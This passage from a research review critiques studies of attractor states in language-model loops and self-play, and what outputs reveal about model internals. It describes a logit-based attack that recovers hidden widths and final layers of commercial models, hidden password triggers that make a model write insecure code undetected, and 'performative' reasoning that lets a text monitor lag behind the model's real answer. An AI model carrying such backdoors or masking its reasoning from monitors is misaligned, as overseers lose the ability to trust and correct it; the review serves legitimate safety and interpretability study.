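| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

When the loop kept the full history, about 400 tokens were enough to move half the runs out of their starting cluster for the rest of the experiment. It took about 1,500 tokens to keep half the runs in one particular new cluster. Kaplanski concludes that lasting redirection depends on how much history the loop keeps.

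This is plausible, because text that has dropped out of the context can't affect the model directly. But the results at 400 tokens, a dose that Kaplanski tested with and without the memory limit, are weak evidence for it. With the full history, 68% of runs changed cluster immediately, compared with 34.5% under the limit. The limit can't explain that difference. The text was about 10,000 characters long at step 15, and 400 tokens add about 1,600, so the program had not yet cut anything.

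The runs that jumped had almost the same outcomes in both conditions. With the memory limit, 81% ended outside the starting cluster and 46% ended in the same new cluster. With the full history, the figures were 78% and 43%. The higher totals therefore come almost entirely from the larger number of immediate jumps.

A likely explanation for the difference is the clustering, which Kaplanski seems to have fitted separately to each experiment. Estimates for the memory-limited runs varied widely with the clustering used. With a method that finds dense groups, immediate jumps were at 68.5% and persistent escape was at 39.5%. With only four clusters, persistent escape was at 10%. Assigning the texts from both experiments to one common set of clusters would show how much of the difference comes from memory.

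At the largest doses, an immediate jump means little because the text measured just after the injection is the injected passage itself. A 1,000-token passage fills the 4,000 characters that Kaplanski used to assign the cluster. This also helps explain why the last column of the table falls between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. When Kaplanski waited three more steps before recording the new cluster, the dip shrank by about half. When Kaplanski instead ran the loops for another 50 steps, with the original timing and clusters, it shrank by 73%. Repeating a single passage instead of joining several different ones left the dip unchanged, so mixed content was not the cause.

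The share of runs that ended outside their starting cluster varied less between large doses, but Kaplanski did not subtract the rate for undisturbed runs. When 96% of runs jump immediately, this measure is close to the share of runs that are in a different cluster at step 29 than at step 14. Undisturbed runs can also change cluster over those 15 steps, so part of the 74% to 79% may be ordinary drift.

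### When the injected text replaces the loop

Kaplanski also tested two loops that keep only the newest output. In one, the model paraphrased the text, and in the other it summarised and then negated it. Almost any injection, including random words, seemed to redirect these loops. But the injected passage replaced the model's output, so the loop restarted from that passage with none of the old text. This almost guaranteed a high switching rate, which is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the loop would resist a disturbance.

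For a fairer test, Kaplanski showed the model the passage for one step but kept the model's own reply as the next text. Raw switching rates, with 50 runs per condition, were:

| Loop | 80 tokens, passage kept | 80 tokens, shown once | 200 tokens, passage kept | 200 tokens, shown once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, append | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
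| Summarise and negate, replace | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility of the replace loops disappeared. Kaplanski interprets the remaining differences in the "shown once" columns to mean that append loops preserve the effect of a single exposure better than replace loops do. But the append rates of 36% and 40% are close to the 35% floor, so showing the passage once may have had no effect.

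The experiment also lacks a usable baseline switching rate for the replace loops. Its control runs have a switching rate of exactly 0%, even in the append loop, where independent undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about a third of the time in the main experiment. The controls were probably compared with themselves. If undisturbed paraphrase loops also end in different clusters 20% or 30% of the time, the remaining switching in the replace loops could be ordinary sampling variation.

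### Which of these loops are attractors

Kaplanski calls a loop attractor-like if it meets at least three of four criteria:

- An earlier state predicts the cluster in which the run ends.
- The run returns to earlier regions, or stays in one region, more than a comparison without the loop's structure would.
- Different embedding models give similar results.
- The runs contract, alternate, collapse or return after leaving a region.

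All three loops in the table met these criteria, which don't require disturbing a loop and so don't establish that it returns after a disturbance.

The clusters also depend heavily on the starting text. A classifier given the state at step 10 predicted the final cluster of paraphrase loops with 90% accuracy, but with only 60% when the test runs came from prompt families it had not seen in training. Accuracy fell from 91% to 63% for summarise-and-negate loops, but only from 80% to 73% for append loops. A paraphrase loop mostly keeps its subject, so runs that start from different subjects do not end in the same text.

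The alternation between two versions still comes closest to an attractor, because it appears from many different starts and, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, survived small edits after every round. The attractor here is the pattern of alternation, since the two texts differ from one start to the next.

Exact repetition loops meet part of the definition. Under greedy decoding, most prompts led GPT-2 into a loop, although different prompts led to different loops. Its internal states also converged, as expected for a run approaching a cycle. The average distance between a state and the one a full cycle earlier fell from 51% of the states' typical size in the first cycle to about 1% in the twelfth. However, Farid did not change a token in a loop to test whether greedy decoding would restore the loop. With plain sampling, a run can get stuck in a loop but eventually leaves it.

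The evidence is weakest for the append loops. Their clusters correspond mainly to styles, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial, and runs on different subjects can share one. But only 13 of the 69 runs that a 400-token passage moved out of their cluster returned to it, though a passage that long is not a small disturbance. At 20 tokens, raw switching was only 7 points above the floor, which could mean that runs returned or that the passage never moved them. To tell which, a researcher would need to follow the runs that a short passage did move and compare how often they return with how often undisturbed runs enter the same cluster by chance.

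## Two copies of a model in conversation

Two instances of one model can also form a feedback loop, with each reply becoming the other instance's next input. Researchers call this *self-play*. It is an append loop in which both instances see the whole transcript. The best-known result comes from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports conversations between two instances given open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic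 called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The researchers counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, or three times per turn. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "love" in 95%. A single conversation can skew an average, though. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses. The share of conversations that contain a symbol is a better guide to how common it was, and no emoji appeared in more than two thirds of them. The conversations therefore seem to have differed more in how they ended than in what they first discussed.

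Anthropic also ran automated audits, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns, so the state does not require an open prompt. In one, where the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with fragments of Zen Buddhism.

When the two instances could end an open conversation at any point, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence began. That final state therefore depends on a rule that keeps the conversation going after the model would have ended it.

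In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Bowman said that a prompt can steer the conversation elsewhere. But if the prompt only names a topic, he said, the instances discuss it, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then drift into the bliss state. This would mean that conversations converge from different starting points, though Bowman gave no counts. These observations support the term "attractor-like", but none shows whether a settled conversation returns to the same state after a disturbance. Testing that would require inserting text, as Kaplanski did.

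### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with varied phrasings of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The researchers recorded each conversation's main topic and how it ended.

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between instances of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common main topic was the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%), the performative side of the exchange for Opus 4.6 (46%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%).

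The endings also changed across model generations. Claude Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state in 32% of conversations, with capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. No model from the 4.5 generation onward ended this way. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of conversations, respectively. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the instances remained coherent but talked repetitively about being unable to finish. The average number of emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

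These figures are hard to compare with those from 2025 because the two cards classified conversations differently. The earlier card counted every conversation that touched on consciousness, while the later one assigned each conversation a single main topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of the later card, reports consciousness as the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations. The figure for the same model a year before was 90% to 100%, and both can be right because a conversation can touch on consciousness while being mainly about something else.

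Some of the apparent change between models may also come from how the conversations were categorized. Mythos Preview's uncertainty was mostly about its own experience, which a broader category would count as talk about consciousness. The 2025 description of the bliss state included emoji exchanges and silence, while the 2026 analysis treated these as separate endings. But categories can't explain all of the change in endings, because circular but coherent discussion of how to say goodbye is a different outcome from pages of infinity symbols. If none of a model's 200 conversations ended in the bliss state, the rule of three puts its true rate below about 1.5% under those conditions.

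Anthropic found that, in all the models, some conversations began with a small task the instances had invented. The instances abandoned it within a few turns, then either tried to end the conversation or fell into repetition. The system cards for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) have no section on self-play conversations.

### Models from other developers

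In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) compared models from different developers by running 30-turn conversations from five open prompts. Each model's conversations developed in roughly the same way across the prompts, but the models differed from each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed systems and procedures, then kept refining them. xAI's Grok drifted into strings of loosely connected words.

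Five conversations per model give only a rough picture. Even if all five end the same way, a different ending could occur in up to 45% of runs, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. The researchers also judged the patterns by reading the transcripts, not with a fixed outcome map. One reader noted that the instances of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to identify both speakers as AI systems immediately, and asked whether those runs had used a system prompt other than the stated one, "You are a helpful assistant".

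Some informal variations test how easily a pattern gives way:

- *A concrete topic.* When GPT-5.2 had to talk about climbing, it moved from climbing styles to disputes over how gyms grade their routes. It ended by repeating short slogans such as "Grades are local."
- *A ban.* The researchers told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks, write code or number its versions. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the model had built a branching decision procedure.
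- *A ban and a topic together.* In three runs, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing until the end, although it analysed falls in the same technical style.
- *A simulated user.* One instance played a human user. With Grok, the conversation still escalated, this time into capitalised messages about fantasy football and video games. With Claude, it became a long series of goodbyes.

The ban is the most interesting of these because the pattern came back even though the instructions stayed in the context. But this was a single conversation, and a long list of forbidden activities may have kept the model's attention on them.

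### The Olmo checkpoints

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which part of training produces a pattern. Aryaj and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Olmo, whose developers publish *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), and ran five conversations at each checkpoint.

| Training stage | What the conversations became |
|---|---|
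| Early supervised fine-tuning (step 1,000) | Repeated safety guidelines and offers of help, with ever longer chains of postscripts |
| Late supervised fine-tuning (step 6,000) | Real topics, but all five runs ended up repeating the same text word for word |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | More varied: programming tutorials, fantasy stories, plans for a festival |
| Early reinforcement learning (steps 50 and 500) | The richest content, including physics and gene editing |
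| Later reinforcement learning (step 2,300) | Four of five runs became short, meditative exchanges |

The pattern clearly shifted during training, which is hard to explain if the pattern depends only on the conversation format or on what the base model learned. The differences between neighbouring stages are less certain. When four out of five runs are meditative, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

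The released models showed no single attractor. Their conversations covered varied subjects, and some ended in loops of elaborate farewells, worded differently each time but with the same structure.

The results also differ from those of Karouzos and colleagues, who found that training on pairs of answers made Olmo's outputs less varied. They compared separate answers to one prompt, while the self-play experiment was about how a long conversation develops. A model may give similar answers to a single question and still be better at keeping a conversation moving.

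### Where debates end

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, replaced open prompts with debates on 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In each 20-turn debate, one participant had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it. Ko and Geiping compared self-play with *mixed play*, in which the two participants are different models.

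They converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. This removes most of the difference between a message about uniforms and one about executions, leaving differences in style and approach. They then examined the *endpoints*, the last messages of the conversations.

Their *basin separation score* measures whether a model's endpoints form a region of their own. The spread W(A) is the average squared distance between model A's endpoints and their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The score uses the model B for which this distance is smallest:

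S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that the nearest rival lies farther away than the model's own spread. But every score must be above 1, because

D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two centres)².

If two models had exactly the same centre, the score would be 1 + W(B)/W(A), which is 2 when their spreads are equal. This is the appropriate null, and it follows from the spreads that Ko and Geiping published:

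| Model | Nearest rival | Score | Score if the centres coincided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Gemini Flash | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini Flash | 2.31 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (10 turns only) | Gemini Flash | 1.84 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini Flash | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Grok 4.1 | Gemini Flash | 1.55 | 1.23 |
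| Nemotron | Gemini Flash | 1.50 | 1.19 |

The models have different centres. The squared distances between these centres range from 0.08 to 0.41, while chance alone would produce about 0.01 to 0.03 with 20 topics per model. Gemini Flash scores high mostly because its own endpoints cluster tightly.

The regions are broad, however. Grok's endpoints are typically farther from Grok's centre than that centre is from Gemini Flash's. Ko and Geiping also computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when points lie about as close to another group as to their own. In a two-dimensional projection, grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of only 0.066. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032, so the endpoints still clustered more by model than by topic.

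Three checks support the claim that the regions are a property of the models. The models still moved to different regions when both participants had a neutral role and no side to defend. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar places. A second embedding model gave broadly similar results. These checks show that the endpoints are reproducible, but not that a conversation would return to its region after a disturbance.

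It is also unclear whether a model's conversations on different topics become more alike, as they should if they were approaching a common attractor. For five of the eight models, the spread across topics was larger at the last turn than at the first. But six models had exactly the same spread at the first turn, presumably because that turn was the shared opening statement. A better comparison would start from each model's own first reply.

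### How models pull each other

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's endpoint moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. They called this fraction the *partnerward pull*, α. A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means moving all the way. For model A with partner B on the same topic,

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²,

where a and b are the two self-play endpoints and m is A's endpoint in the mixed conversation. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano most (0.67). The figure for nano comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini, so it says little about how nano would respond to other partners.

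α can be positive even if the partner has no effect. In that case, m and a are just two independent runs of model A. If a happens to fall unusually far from b, m will probably be closer to b, and the formula counts this as movement towards the partner. Without influence, the average α is about V(A) / (d² + V(A) + V(B)), where V is the variance between a model's runs on one topic and d is the distance between the two models' typical endpoints. If the variances are equal and d² is twice as large as either one, this average is about 0.25. Ko and Geiping could measure this baseline by comparing repeated self-play runs.

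The asymmetry between models holds up better. When Gemini Flash debated Claude Haiku, Gemini's α exceeded Haiku's by 0.48, and the gap between GPT-4o mini and Haiku was 0.51. The baseline effect should make the more variable model look more easily moved. Haiku's endpoints varied more across topics than either partner's did, so if its repeated runs also varied more, the effect would have narrowed both gaps.

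The content of the messages changed as well. Ko and Geiping had another language model score the messages for eight traits, including flattery and *meta-commentary*, or talk about the conversation itself. Haiku produced the most meta-commentary in self-play, and its partners produced more of it with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Similarly, partners of Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 used more flattery with those models than with copies of themselves.

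When two different models talked to each other, their final messages were also closer together than the final messages from each model's conversations with a copy of itself. The distance was 24% smaller on average, 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano, and about the same for Grok paired with Gemini Flash. Some of this reduction is expected, because the two final messages of one conversation usually discuss the same point, while final messages from separate conversations may not.

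### Clusters that a question may create

Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, tried to map a model's attractors without running long conversations. Bricknell gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset and, at the end of each, asked it to feel into the part of itself that was "most alive right now". Bricknell then grouped the answers by their embeddings, and four methods of choosing the number of clusters all gave five.

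A reader objected that the final prompt strongly influenced the results. The prompt was a request for feelings in their rawest form, so the clusters may reflect how the model answers that kind of question after different conversations. The reader suggested repeating the experiment with a very different question, such as a request to describe the model's current processing state. If the clusters disappeared, the map would describe an interaction between the conversation and the question. Bricknell welcomed the suggestion.

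The agreement between the four methods does not resolve this objection, since all of them used the same answers. Bricknell also predicted the clusters from the earlier conversations, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not resolve the objection either, because an answer about feelings would naturally reflect the conversation before it. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster was "sensual / embodied".

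Even if the clusters persisted when the question changed, that would not show that they are attractors. Bricknell collected one answer per conversation and did not let the model continue, so the experiment can reveal output modes but not whether runs settle into them. The conversations also came from a dataset rather than from DeepSeek itself, and Bricknell lists using the model's own conversations as a next step.

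### Why conversations might drift this way

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025) attributes the bliss state to small biases that build up. When people repeatedly ask ChatGPT to reproduce an image, slight distortions accumulate until the picture is a caricature. Alexander argues that Claude has a similarly slight tendency to talk about consciousness and spirituality, too weak to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. In self-play, each instance responds to the other's tendency and adds to it.

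Whether a bias grows depends on how strongly a model responds to the messages it receives. Suppose each reply contains g times the spiritual content of the previous message, plus a fixed addition of 0.01. If g is 0.5, the content levels off at 0.02, which is too little to notice. If g is 0.99, it levels off at 1, a hundred times the addition. If g is above 1, it grows until something else limits it. Researchers could measure g by giving a model scripted messages with different amounts of spiritual language and scoring its replies.

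Amplification does not explain why the bias is towards spirituality. Alexander attributes this to the character that Anthropic trained. If developers train a model to be friendly, compassionate and curious, it may imitate the sort of person who has those traits, whom Alexander describes as "kind of a hippie". Bowman and Fish discuss a related idea from *The Void*, an essay by nostalgebraist. In that account, developers never fully defined the assistant character, so the model fills it in from patterns in its training text.

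Bowman found Alexander's account about right. Fish expected self-play to push some tendency to an extreme, but was surprised that this one dominated so completely. An interviewer raised the stronger objection that amplification should make the conversations more and more intense, but they eventually become calm and then nearly silent. Fish agreed that the distinct phases do not fit a simple extrapolation.

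The amplifying partner may not be necessary. When a user repeatedly sent only "hi" to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model invented stories and escalated them over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies then shrank to a single emoji or "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies.

The drift towards agreement is not unique to Claude either. In Ko and Geiping's debates, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the participants were defending opposite sides. Olmo's meditative runs show that a model can develop this style without Anthropic's character training. That training may explain why Claude's version was so consistent, but a general habit of agreeing and being pleasant could account for much of the warmth. To test the role of character, researchers would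 need to train two characters into the same base model and compare their self-play. The existing Claude models cannot be used for this test because, as Bowman pointed out, their training differs in many other ways.

Aryaj and colleagues mention another theory, that long conversations take models outside the situations they trained on, and they fall back on the repetitive behaviour of a base model. This fits the loops and word salad better than it fits the content, since Olmo's loops during supervised fine-tuning consisted of polite offers of help, which are typical of an assistant. Olmo's public checkpoints would allow a more direct test. If the model reverts, the fine-tuned and base versions should assign similar probabilities to the late turns, but not to the early ones. Other researchers have looked for such drift in a model's internal activations.

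*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that the state reflects breakdown or confusion rather than a preference for spiritual conversation. It is hard to tell from the transcripts alone, because a confused model and one that prefers the subject could write the same words.

The requirement to keep talking probably explains the quiet endings better than any of these theories. Claude Opus 4 stopped after about seven turns when allowed to, Mythos Preview discussed its inability to finish, and Olmo repeated its farewells. Once both instances have said goodbye, a short reply or an emoji is a natural next message, and each one makes another more likely. Researchers could test this by giving the instances a new task as soon as they start to say goodbye. If the requirement to keep talking is the cause, the instances should not fall silent while they still have work to do. If they turn to gratitude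 and cosmic unity during the task, amplification would be the better explanation.

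## What output statistics can and cannot show about a model's internals

The "spiritual bliss" transcripts could come from a confused model or from one that prefers the subject, and more transcripts of the same kind may not show which. This follows from a general argument, although researchers can learn more from outputs than that argument first seems to imply.

### Two systems with the same outputs

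Suppose two systems give the same next-token probabilities after every possible text. By the chain rule, they also give every whole text the same probability, so they are equally likely to produce any given set of runs. Researchers calculate outcome distributions, branching factors and switching rates from such runs, so these match too. Resampling does not distinguish the systems either, because it draws from the same next-token probabilities after a chosen beginning.

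One of the systems could be a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The other could be a lookup table that gives the transformer's next-token probabilities for every possible text. A program finds the row for the current text, samples a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The program does no arithmetic and combines no facts, but its written solutions to a maths problem have the same distribution as the transformer's, with forks in the same places.

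Nobody could build this table, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, texts of up to 1,000 tokens would need about 10^4000 rows. A small version is easy to make, though. A program that adds two numbers below 100 can carry digits or look up the answer in a table of 10,000 sums, and its answers within that range don't show which method it uses. Asking it to add a three-digit number would show this if the table has no row for that sum. The argument therefore requires the systems to match on every input that someone might try, not just on a benchmark.

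Real transformers have exact equivalents as well. In its last step, a transformer multiplies a list of internal numbers h, the final hidden state, by a matrix W. This gives the token scores, or *logits*. If W becomes WG for some invertible matrix G, and the earlier layers produce G⁻¹h instead of h, the logits stay the same:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proves that an outsider who sees only a transformer's logits cannot recover its output projection matrix W exactly, because two networks with different weights can produce identical outputs.

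### Ruling out a mechanism

Outputs rule out any mechanism that would produce a different distribution. Suppose the proposal is that a model ignores everything more than 100 tokens back. A researcher can change a word 500 tokens back, keep the rest of the text the same and sample again. If the outcome distribution shifts by more than sampling noise can explain, the proposal is wrong.

A model's size can also rule out the possibility that it looks up every answer in a table. A model with 8 billion parameters in a 16-bit format stores about 1.3 × 10^11 bits, far too few for a separate row for each of the 10^40 possible ten-token texts. If samples show that it answers a wide range of new questions well, it must be reusing the same parts to compute many different answers.

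Editing or resampling text also supports causal claims about text. When Bigelow's team replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the answers changed, so the choice of that token affected the answer. The same would be true of the lookup table. Macar and colleagues similarly point out that reasoning text can influence what a model does without explaining its internals.

Sampled completions describe the text a model will produce better than they describe what happens inside it. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) sampled completions of sentences that allow two grammatical readings. It treated the share of completions that fit one reading as the degree to which the model expected that reading, and concluded that models can track several readings in parallel. But the same shares could come from a model that represents both readings at once or from one that settles on a reading only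 when it writes the next words.

*Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) looked at the model's hidden states. After the verb "lit", the hidden states showed an ambiguity that the surprisal of the next word, "by", did not reveal. That surprisal covers only one word, so sampling whole completions might have revealed the ambiguity without access to the hidden states.

### Measuring a model's width from its logits

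Full token probabilities can reveal the size of a model's hidden state precisely. For example, a model might have three tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden state that is a single number h. If its output matrix W contains the numbers 2, 1 and −1, every prompt gives logits of 2h, h and −h. These logits all lie on one line in three-dimensional space. With a hidden state of d numbers, the logits fill at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary.

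A researcher can therefore collect the logits for many prompts into a matrix, with one row per prompt, and calculate its *rank*, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a linear combination of the others. The rank grows with each new prompt until it reaches d, the model's *hidden dimension* or width. Rounding errors can push the computed rank above d, so researchers look instead for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction.

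Carlini and colleagues tested this on open models. They measured a width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose true width is 2,048, and the correct width of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. They measured 757 for GPT-2 Small because it effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

Commercial services did not return all the logits, but some let users add a bias to chosen tokens and see the log-probabilities of the top five. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the rest by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five and comparing them with a reference token. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to an unknown matrix G, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*,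 independently estimated it at about 4,096. They also note that the space of possible logits works as a signature of a model, so a user could detect an unannounced update, which would be useful to anyone collecting an ensemble over several weeks.

Ordinary sampling is far too imprecise for this. Estimating the log-probability of a token with probability 0.01 to within an error of 0.001 takes about 100 million draws, and most tokens are much rarer. Carlini and colleagues found ways to recover logits without seeing any probabilities, but these depend on adjusting logit biases until a different token becomes the most likely.

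OpenAI and Google have since made the attack harder. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the logits so that their rank no longer gives the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding dimensions of faint random noise, which hardly affected its predictions. A lookup table that stored the same logits would also have the same rank, even though it has no hidden state. The rank therefore shows the width only if the model ends in a layer of the usual kind and the provider has not disguised the width.

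Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) show theoretically that an algorithm can efficiently learn any language model whose output distribution is low-rank, a class that includes hidden Markov models (simple models with an unseen state that changes at random). The algorithm recovers the distribution, but the copy may produce it in a completely different way from the original.

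### Triggers that nobody has tried

So far we have assumed that a researcher knows the whole distribution. In practice, researchers have a limited number of runs on a limited number of prompts. More runs of a prompt lower the rule-of-three bound on the probability of an unseen outcome, but they give no information about untried prompts.

Suppose model A writes ordinary code, and model B gives the same probabilities except that it writes insecure code once an eight-token password appears in the text. If the password never appears in a study, the collected runs are equally probable under A and B. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so by Bayes' rule the runs don't change the odds between the models. A researcher who gave the hidden trigger a 1% chance beforehand should still give it 1% after a million such runs.

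Guessing the password is infeasible. With 10,000 tokens there are 10^32 candidates, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 3 × 10^18 years.

Common triggers are much easier to find. If 1% of real requests set off the behaviour, a random sample of 300 requests has only about a 5% chance of missing them all. Testing on randomly chosen real requests therefore puts an upper limit on how often ordinary users will meet the behaviour, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the password.

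The weights of A and B must differ somewhere, so researchers with access to the weights can look for the difference, although they may not recognise it. Studies that compare outputs with internals have mostly addressed the easier question of whether an event visible in the outputs also appears in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer.

### Steering before and after a fork

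*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined Forking Paths Analysis with *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and four questions on which its most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten runs.

To steer the model toward a target answer, they averaged the activations from 500 runs that ended in that answer and subtracted the average from 500 runs that ended in something else. They added the resulting vector at a chosen token of the base path and at every token the model wrote afterwards, then sampled ten continuations. Steering success is the share of continuations that gave the target answer, minus that answer's share without steering.

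In the main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the task is to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the base path ended with a 3% loss. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the share of continuations with the correct answer fell sharply. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well up to that token but almost never after it.

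The activations therefore confirm the fork that resampling found. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between steering success and the target answer's unsteered probability was 0.57 in this example and averaged 0.64 over the four questions. With ten continuations per point, each success rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the sharp drop is better evidence than the exact correlation.

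The correlation that Zur and colleagues report shows that steering towards an answer works while that answer still has a reasonable probability. This is narrower than their conclusion that steering works best when the model is uncertain. If the model's probability were split among three answers, it would be very uncertain, but the same correlation would predict that steering towards a fourth would fail. The word "loss" is also a simple explanation for the drop in steering success, because steering changes the activations but leaves the word in the text that the model continues from.

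In a second experiment, they trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from activations, to predict the outcome distribution at each token. The test covered ten algebra questions. The error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.11 for probes on Llama's own activations and 0.19 for probes on those of Gemma 2 2B, a different model that read the same text. Always predicting the most common answer with certainty gave an error of 0.85.

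Most of the information was thus available to another model reading the text. Zur and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference reflects decision-making inside Llama that does not appear in the text. This is possible, but a linear formula may also extract the same information more easily from one model than from the other. The test tokens also seem to come from the same texts as the training tokens. Bigelow and colleagues later found that neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe could do well partly by identifying the position in the text. Testing the probe on texts not used in training would settle this.

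### Predicting an answer before the text states it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early a reasoning model's answer becomes predictable, using two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three methods at successive points in the reasoning:

- A probe predicts the model's final answer from its activations so far.
- Forced answering stops the reasoning and makes the model choose an answer.
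- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports the answer it has settled on, if any.

On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

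Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose through the text. A difference near zero means that the answer became predictable from the written reasoning at about the same rate as it did with the other method.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
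| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning is *performative* when it continues as if the question were open although the model is already confident of its answer. In this case, the activations contradict a literal reading of the text but agree with the results of forced answering. Forced answering needs only outputs, so a researcher without access to the activations would have reached much the same conclusion.

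The monitor's delay is partly due to its instructions, which were to give no answer until the text pointed to one. An accurate probe shows that the answer is predictable, not that the model has made a decision, and an easy question may make the answer predictable before any reasoning takes place. Resampling could test whether the outcome is settled. If the probe gives B a probability of 95% after the first paragraph, about 95% of fresh continuations should end in B. Boppana and colleagues think a thorough resampling analysis would take too much compute for models of this size, but 30 continuations from one early point in each of a few dozen texts would be informative.

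A linear probe on a single token's activations performed near chance, but a probe that learned which earlier tokens to weight most heavily succeeded. This adds to the doubt about whether Zur and colleagues' linear probes would work on new texts, though the models and tasks were different.

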